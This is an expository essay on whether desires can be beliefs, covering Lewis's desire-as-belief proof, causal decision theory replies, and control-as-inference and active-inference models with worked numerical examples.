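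These theories have trouble explaining disagreement. If Clare calls the appointment good and a colleague denies it, each is only reporting an attitude, and both reports could be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. Their reply works best for "right", since two people with the same values may differ only because one has information the other lacks.

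It is harder to see why the meaning would change by exactly the right amount. Someone can be certain that she mildly approves of a new umbrella. If "good" means "I approve", she believes with probability 1 that the umbrella is good, although she only weakly desires it. Her belief about what she approves of also seems to follow from her attitude, whereas Hume's opponents wanted beliefs to produce desires. Bradley and Stefánsson also point out that a version with only two levels of goodness still gives the wrong answer about Ann and Bob.

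Bradley and Stefánsson also need a shift of meaning, because learning A changes none of the conditional probabilities in Broome's formula, yet A's news value falls to 0 when A becomes certain. They therefore let worlds move between levels of goodness. If the shopper learns that the weekend will be hot, a hot weekend moves from level 0.75 to level 0. The order of the worlds stays the same, so someone who believes in objective goodness can accept this, much as she can accept measuring mountains from a new sea level.

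They also defend a version of desire-as-belief with many levels of goodness, in which V(A) is calculated by multiplying each level by the probability that A is good to that degree, then adding the results. Lewis's results about conditionals don't rule this out if the content of the propositions changes as the agent learns. But Lewis's complaint that this is too easy seems to apply here too, unless something besides the equation determines which worlds belong to "A is good to degree 10" in each state of mind.

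### Does causal decision theory help?

Lewis accepted causal decision theory as an account of choice, but he measured desirability with Jeffrey's evidential formula. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that an opponent of Hume can avoid the conclusion of Lewis's proof by adopting a version of causal decision theory. If desirability is measured causally, learning A can change A's value even if the values of complete outcomes stay fixed.

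In Newcomb's problem, the causal value of taking both boxes changes when an agent learns that she will take both. If she is 50 per cent confident that the opaque box contains the million, the value is $501,000. If she then learns that she will take both, her confidence falls to 1 per cent and the value falls to $11,000. Invariance therefore fails for causal value, and Lewis's argument assumes Invariance, so it doesn't go through.

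Williams rebuilds the argument for two common versions of causal decision theory. In the version that uses dependency hypotheses, he considers an agent who is certain which hypothesis is true. In Newcomb's problem, this agent would already know what is in the opaque box. For her, the causal and evidential calculations agree, so Lewis's original proof applies. The thesis was supposed to hold for every rational agent, so one kind of exception is enough to refute it. Williams gives a similar argument for a version based on objective chances.

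The proof fails for a third version, which uses the probabilities of conditionals such as "if A were the case, something good would happen". If we take this conditional to be A°, then supposing that A is true leaves its probability unchanged, as the thesis requires. But Williams thinks following this version would lead to terrible choices. Suppose the devil offers you two Smarties to toss a coin a billion times, but you will go to hell if every toss lands heads. If you refuse, you get one Smartie. On some theories of conditionals, "if I tossed the coin a billion times, it wouldn't land heads every time" is simply true. The decision rule then gives hell no weight, so it ranks playing above refusing.

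Williams acknowledges that this objection depends on particular theories of conditionals, but he expects similar trouble whenever the rule's probabilities differ from the objective chances. He concludes that causal decision theory offers "no shortcut" to the desire-as-belief thesis. Changing the decision theory doesn't help with Ann and Bob either, because saving both is still about twice as valuable as saving one.

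Byrne and Hájek suggest two other ways to resist the proof. One could argue that it concerns only extremely idealised agents, or that decision theory cannot express what Hume's opponents believe. The first reply seems to be of little help to anyone who thinks that a perfectly rational person would desire things exactly as much as she believed them to be good.

### Does the result support Hume?

The arguments count against the claim that the strength of a desire always equals the agent's confidence in one fixed proposition about goodness. Hume's opponents don't have to make that claim. They can accept Broome's formula and add that beliefs about how good the world would be determine what a rational person wants. Hume's followers can accept the same formula, but they think a world's goodness ultimately depends on people's desires. Lewis claimed only to defend Hume against "one sort of opponent".

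The thesis would not have refuted Hume even if it had been true. Michael Smith, who defends Hume's theory of motivation, allows that rationality might require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. The beliefs and desires could still be separate states, and an irrational person could have one without the other.

Bradley and Stefánsson add that some of Hume's followers would also like a version of the thesis, perhaps that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it would satisfy her considered desires. This has the same form as the equation Lewis attacked, with "A would satisfy my desires" in place of "A would be good". If his proof works, it counts against both sides, at least where people are uncertain about what would satisfy them.

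One hiker has grown tired of cities and the other has not. They agree about where each path might lead, but they choose different paths. An opponent of Hume could say that they have different beliefs about which destination is better, and a follower of Hume that they only have different tastes. Broome's formula would give the same numbers in either case.

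## Can a goal be written as a prediction?

Lewis attacked the view that to want something is to believe it would be good. A more radical proposal leaves goodness out and treats a goal as a prediction about what will happen. A thirsty person would then reach for a glass because she expects to be drinking soon.

Two research programmes express this idea mathematically. In *control as inference*, which comes from engineering and machine learning, an agent assumes that it will succeed and infers what it will have done. In *active inference*, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an animal predicts observations that suit it and acts to make its predictions come true. The idea appeals partly because computer scientists have good algorithms for inferring hidden causes from data, and if choosing is a kind of inferring, an agent can plan with the same algorithms.

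### Reasoning backwards from success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a true-or-false variable for success to the agent's model of the world. The probability of success grows with the reward:

P(success | state, action) = e^reward

Here e is about 2.718. A probability can't be above 1, so we first subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, which doesn't change how the actions compare. The agent then supposes that it succeeds at every step and uses the laws of probability to infer its actions.

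Writing a goal as a prediction works well when each action has only one possible result. The plan with the highest total reward is then the most probable, and a plan with 2 units less reward is about 7.4 times less probable.

Chance causes trouble. Suppose a safe act pays 1, while a gamble pays 0 or 1.8 at even odds. The gamble's expected reward is only 0.9, so the safe act is better. But the agent averages the exponentials:

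safe act: e¹ = 2.72

gamble: 0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e^1.8 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6.05 = 3.52

If the agent was equally likely to choose either act beforehand, assuming that it succeeds makes the probability that it gambles 56 per cent. Levine explains that one very good outcome can dominate such an average even when very bad outcomes are likely.

The supposition also changes what the agent believes about the gamble. Given that it gambles and succeeds, the probability that it wins is 6.05/(6.05 + 1), or about 0.86, although the odds are even. In effect, the agent assumes that it can influence its luck, at a cost. The cost is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Here it is

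0.858 × ln(0.858/0.5) + 0.142 × ln(0.142/0.5) = 0.28.

With its optimistic odds, the agent expects 0.858 × 1.8 = 1.54 from the gamble. Subtracting the penalty leaves 1.26, which is still more than the safe act's 1.

By the same trade between probability and utility that Bolker's theorem allows, we could also describe this agent as having accurate beliefs and a utility of e^reward instead of reward. On that description it isn't deluded, but it still doesn't want what its designer meant by the rewards.

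### Holding the odds fixed

Levine's remedy is to let the agent revise its probabilities for its own actions but not for how the world responds. The agent then maximises expected reward plus the *entropy* of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads them over the options. The probability of each act is proportional to e raised to its expected reward, so the safe act gets a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the gamble gets e^0.9 = 2.46. The agent now prefers the safe act because it averages the rewards before taking the exponential.

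The agent only weakly prefers the safe act, choosing it 52.5 per cent of the time. If we multiply all the rewards by ten, entropy matters less and the figure rises to 73 per cent. The same change makes the uncorrected agent more reckless, with odds of nearly 1,500 to 1 in favour of gambling.

Writing a goal as a prediction causes trouble because the calculation treats success as evidence, and evidence should change an agent's beliefs about everything it bears on, including the odds of a gamble. The probabilities alone don't distinguish success the agent wants from success it has observed. The designer has to add a rule that keeps the goal from changing some beliefs, which separates goals from beliefs again.

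*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) tested a correction with the same purpose. In one computer game, an agent that could see only the nine squares around it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 4 per cent of 100 attempts without the correction and 89 per cent with it.

The correction didn't help in a maze where the agent could settle for a reward of 0.33 or try for 1. The uncorrected agent took the 0.33 every time, so conditioning on success doesn't always lead to recklessness. The corrected agent sometimes tried for more and averaged only 0.18. Neither agent ever visited a place that would have shown it where the larger reward was.

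### Expected free energy

Active inference gives the agent a reason to look for such clues. In this theory, the *surprise* of an observation is −ln P(observation), so the less probable an observation is under the agent's model, the more surprising it is. Perception reduces *variational free energy*, an upper limit on surprise that the agent can calculate, by improving the model. To choose between plans, the agent uses *expected free energy*, and the plan with the lowest figure is the most probable choice. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, gives the usual division into two parts:

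expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

*Risk* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's predicted observations from its preferred ones. *Ambiguity* is how uncertain its observations would remain, on average, if it knew the hidden state of the world. Nuijten and colleagues add a third term that favours learning about the model itself.

The agent has to state its preferences as probabilities. For the possible rewards of the safe act and the gamble, we can calculate e^reward and rescale the values so that they add up to 1. A reward of 0 gets a preferred probability of 0.10, a reward of 1 gets 0.28 and a reward of 1.8 gets 0.62. The gamble's ambiguity depends on where its randomness comes from. If a coin already lying under a cup decides the payout, an agent that knew this hidden state would know the reward, so the ambiguity is 0. If the payout is pure noise that no hidden state determines,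 the ambiguity is ln 2, or 0.69.

| | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Gamble on the hidden coin | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Gamble on pure noise | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.38 |

The agent therefore favours the safe act over the noisy gamble, but favours the gamble on the coin over the safe act. We can see why by rearranging the formula:

−expected free energy = expected log of the preferred probability + information gain

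The first term favours the safe act by 0.1, the difference in expected reward. But the gamble on the coin also reveals how the coin landed, which counts for 0.69 even if the agent will never use the information. Kouw puts an adjustable weight on information gain. At a weight of 1, the agent minimises expected free energy, and at 0 it ignores information gain. In this example, the agent would choose the gamble at any weight above about 0.14.

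Curiosity helped in Nuijten and colleagues' experiments, but the results don't show that an agent has to value information for itself. In the maze with the guaranteed 0.33, their information-seeking agent visited the clue every time and always earned 1. An agent that scored fixed sequences of actions by expected free energy visited it only 66 per cent of the time, because a fixed sequence can't respond to what a clue reveals. A planner that worked out how it would use the clue would visit it just to get the reward.

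Another odd effect of stating preferences as probabilities is that an agent can favour a lottery over a guarantee of the best prize. A guaranteed reward of 1.8, the best prize, has a risk of 0.48 because the preferred distribution gives it a probability of only 0.62. A lottery that pays 0, 1 and 1.8 with exactly the preferred probabilities has a risk of 0, so the agent favours it if hidden states determine its result. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes that control as inference needs no desired distribution over outcomes, and asks whether stating preferences this way is wise.

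### Where each framework puts value

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traces the main differences between the two frameworks to where each encodes value. Control as inference adds the success variable and keeps the rest of the model an unbiased description of the world. Active inference adds no variable and instead biases the model towards the observations the agent prefers.

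As a result, an agent that uses control as inference explores only by choosing somewhat at random, while active inference directs the agent towards informative observations. However, the success variable in control as inference lets the agent represent how likely an observation is separately from how good a state is. Millidge and colleagues show that if active inference puts its bias in the probability of an observation given a state, where control as inference effectively puts value, its formula for a partly hidden world becomes the one that control as inference uses for a fully visible world. This happens because the observations then stand for value and no longer tell the agent about the state.

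Millidge and colleagues connect control as inference with the common view in machine learning that perception should describe the world accurately and planning should then use that description. They take active inference to imply that biased perception is crucial to acting well. This doesn't seem to follow for an agent that uses expected free energy. To calculate the gamble's risk, we needed both the probability the agent actually predicted for a reward of 0, which was 0.5, and the probability it preferred, which was 0.10.

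### The dark room

If animals act to avoid surprise, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing would surprise them. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Colin Klein argued that this *dark-room problem* seriously challenges any theory that explains motivation by prediction alone. He thought the proposed solutions either failed to fit the evidence or required impossible amounts of computation.

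The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the problem a misapprehension, because evolution and experience have given most animals a model in which long confinement in the dark is improbable. An agent that gives darkness a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 in the dark, while one that gives it a probability of 0.99 has a surprise of 0.01. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to be in a dark room.

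But people learn, so after a week in the room, someone who revised her beliefs in the normal way would expect darkness and have no reason to leave. Defenders therefore suppose that some predictions, such as the prediction of a full stomach, are "stubborn" and resist evidence. As she gets hungrier, what she feels differs more from this prediction, and she can remove the mismatch only by going out to eat.

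*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum) describes another objection, which Klein raised in 2020. Suppose a person drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". She has to keep this prediction through a long thirst, even though being thirsty without drinking is evidence against it, but drop it as soon as she learns that the water is contaminated. The prediction could include the exception "unless the water is contaminated", but she would need a vast number of exceptions to cover everything that might happen. If her desires were separate from her beliefs, she could stop wanting the water and leave her other beliefs unchanged.

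Defenders also disagree about why people leave dark rooms. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects the reply that they leave because they optimistically expect something better outside. A creature that seeks out dark rooms also pursues the states it expects to be in, yet wanting to sit in the dark is not optimistic.

### Can one state do both jobs?

In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue that psychology needs more than predictions. Their example is someone whose hand is by her side but who wants it to be holding a mug. A single state can't represent both where her hand is and where she wants it to be.

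In these theories, the brain combines a prediction with evidence from the senses, giving each a weight called its *precision*. More weight for one means less for the other. Suppose the mug is 30 cm from the hand. If the prediction "my hand is at the mug" has 90 per cent of the weight, the brain's estimate of the hand's position is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 cm. That may be enough to move the arm, but it places the hand almost at the mug before the arm has moved. If the prediction has 10 per cent of the weight, the estimate is 3 cm, which is nearly right, but the goal barely affects it.

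A defender can say that the brain ignores the senses while it moves and consults them afterwards. Yon and colleagues answer that people watch their own movements and correct a reach partway through if something disturbs it. They accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they don't accept that this is true of every level. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty for theories of how people control their speech.

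Yon and colleagues also point to addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some people with an addiction expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel driven to take it, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe have no effect. This evidence seems weaker than the example of the mug, because a defender can say that a person predicts separately how the drug will feel and what she will do, and that the two predictions can differ.

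Andy Clark gives this kind of reply in *Beyond desire?*, arguing that desires are webs of prior "beliefs", some of which can bring about action. Junker and colleagues explain that, for Clark, these predictions concern what the agent would observe if she acted, cover different lengths of time, and motivate her more strongly the more precision they have. One prediction could then track where the hand is while another moves it towards the mug. That would solve the problem, but only by using one state to track the world and another to change it, which is close to what the critics wanted.

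### Beliefs in a technical sense

Junker and colleagues think both sides have overlooked a change in the theory. In older versions, predictions that resist revision drive action. Since 2015, many versions have used expected free energy instead, and in the standard ones the agent stores its preferred outcomes apart from what it has learned about the world. An agent that prefers to see red but finds blue everywhere will come to expect blue and still prefer red. Junker and colleagues conclude that such an agent has desires in Hume's sense, whatever we call them.

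Friston and colleagues call preferences prior beliefs, and Parr and colleagues say in a 2022 textbook that belief replaces value. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature just means a set of probabilities. How the agent uses those probabilities determines whether they should change to match the world or guide the agent in changing it.

Recent mathematical work gives some support to each side. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and colleagues prove that an agent can plan by minimising ordinary variational free energy, as it does in perception, if we add certain "epistemic priors" to its model. An earlier paper with the same title (2025) called this result the Expected Free Energy theorem. The epistemic priors, however, depend on the probabilities the agent reaches while it plans, whereas an agent normally holds a prior belief before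 it starts to reason.

Kouw's version explicitly prevents goals from changing beliefs. While the agent plans, its beliefs about the present state, the effects of its actions and the source of its observations stay fixed, and only its choice of plan can change. This is essentially Levine's remedy. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), which builds on the epistemic priors, notes that proper planning needs another correction to cancel a bonus that free energy gives for randomness in the agent's actions.

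Other researchers still explain desire as prediction. *Born to act* argues that the brain has no direct access to the outside world, so it can desire only its own internal goal states, which it predicts. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, start from "first priors", predictions that take priority over others. Priority could explain why some predictions motivate action, but to account for Klein's case of contaminated water, a theory must also explain how those predictions change.

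In 2021, Sajid and colleagues proposed a learning rule in which an agent learns what it prefers the same way it learns what to expect, by counting what it observes. Junker and colleagues imagine this agent in a village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, starts to favour spaghetti, and ends up eating it every night. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal came to prefer the obstacles. Junker and colleagues think preferences need a different learning rule, perhaps one borrowed from reinforcement learning, where a single bad meal can put an agent off a dish.
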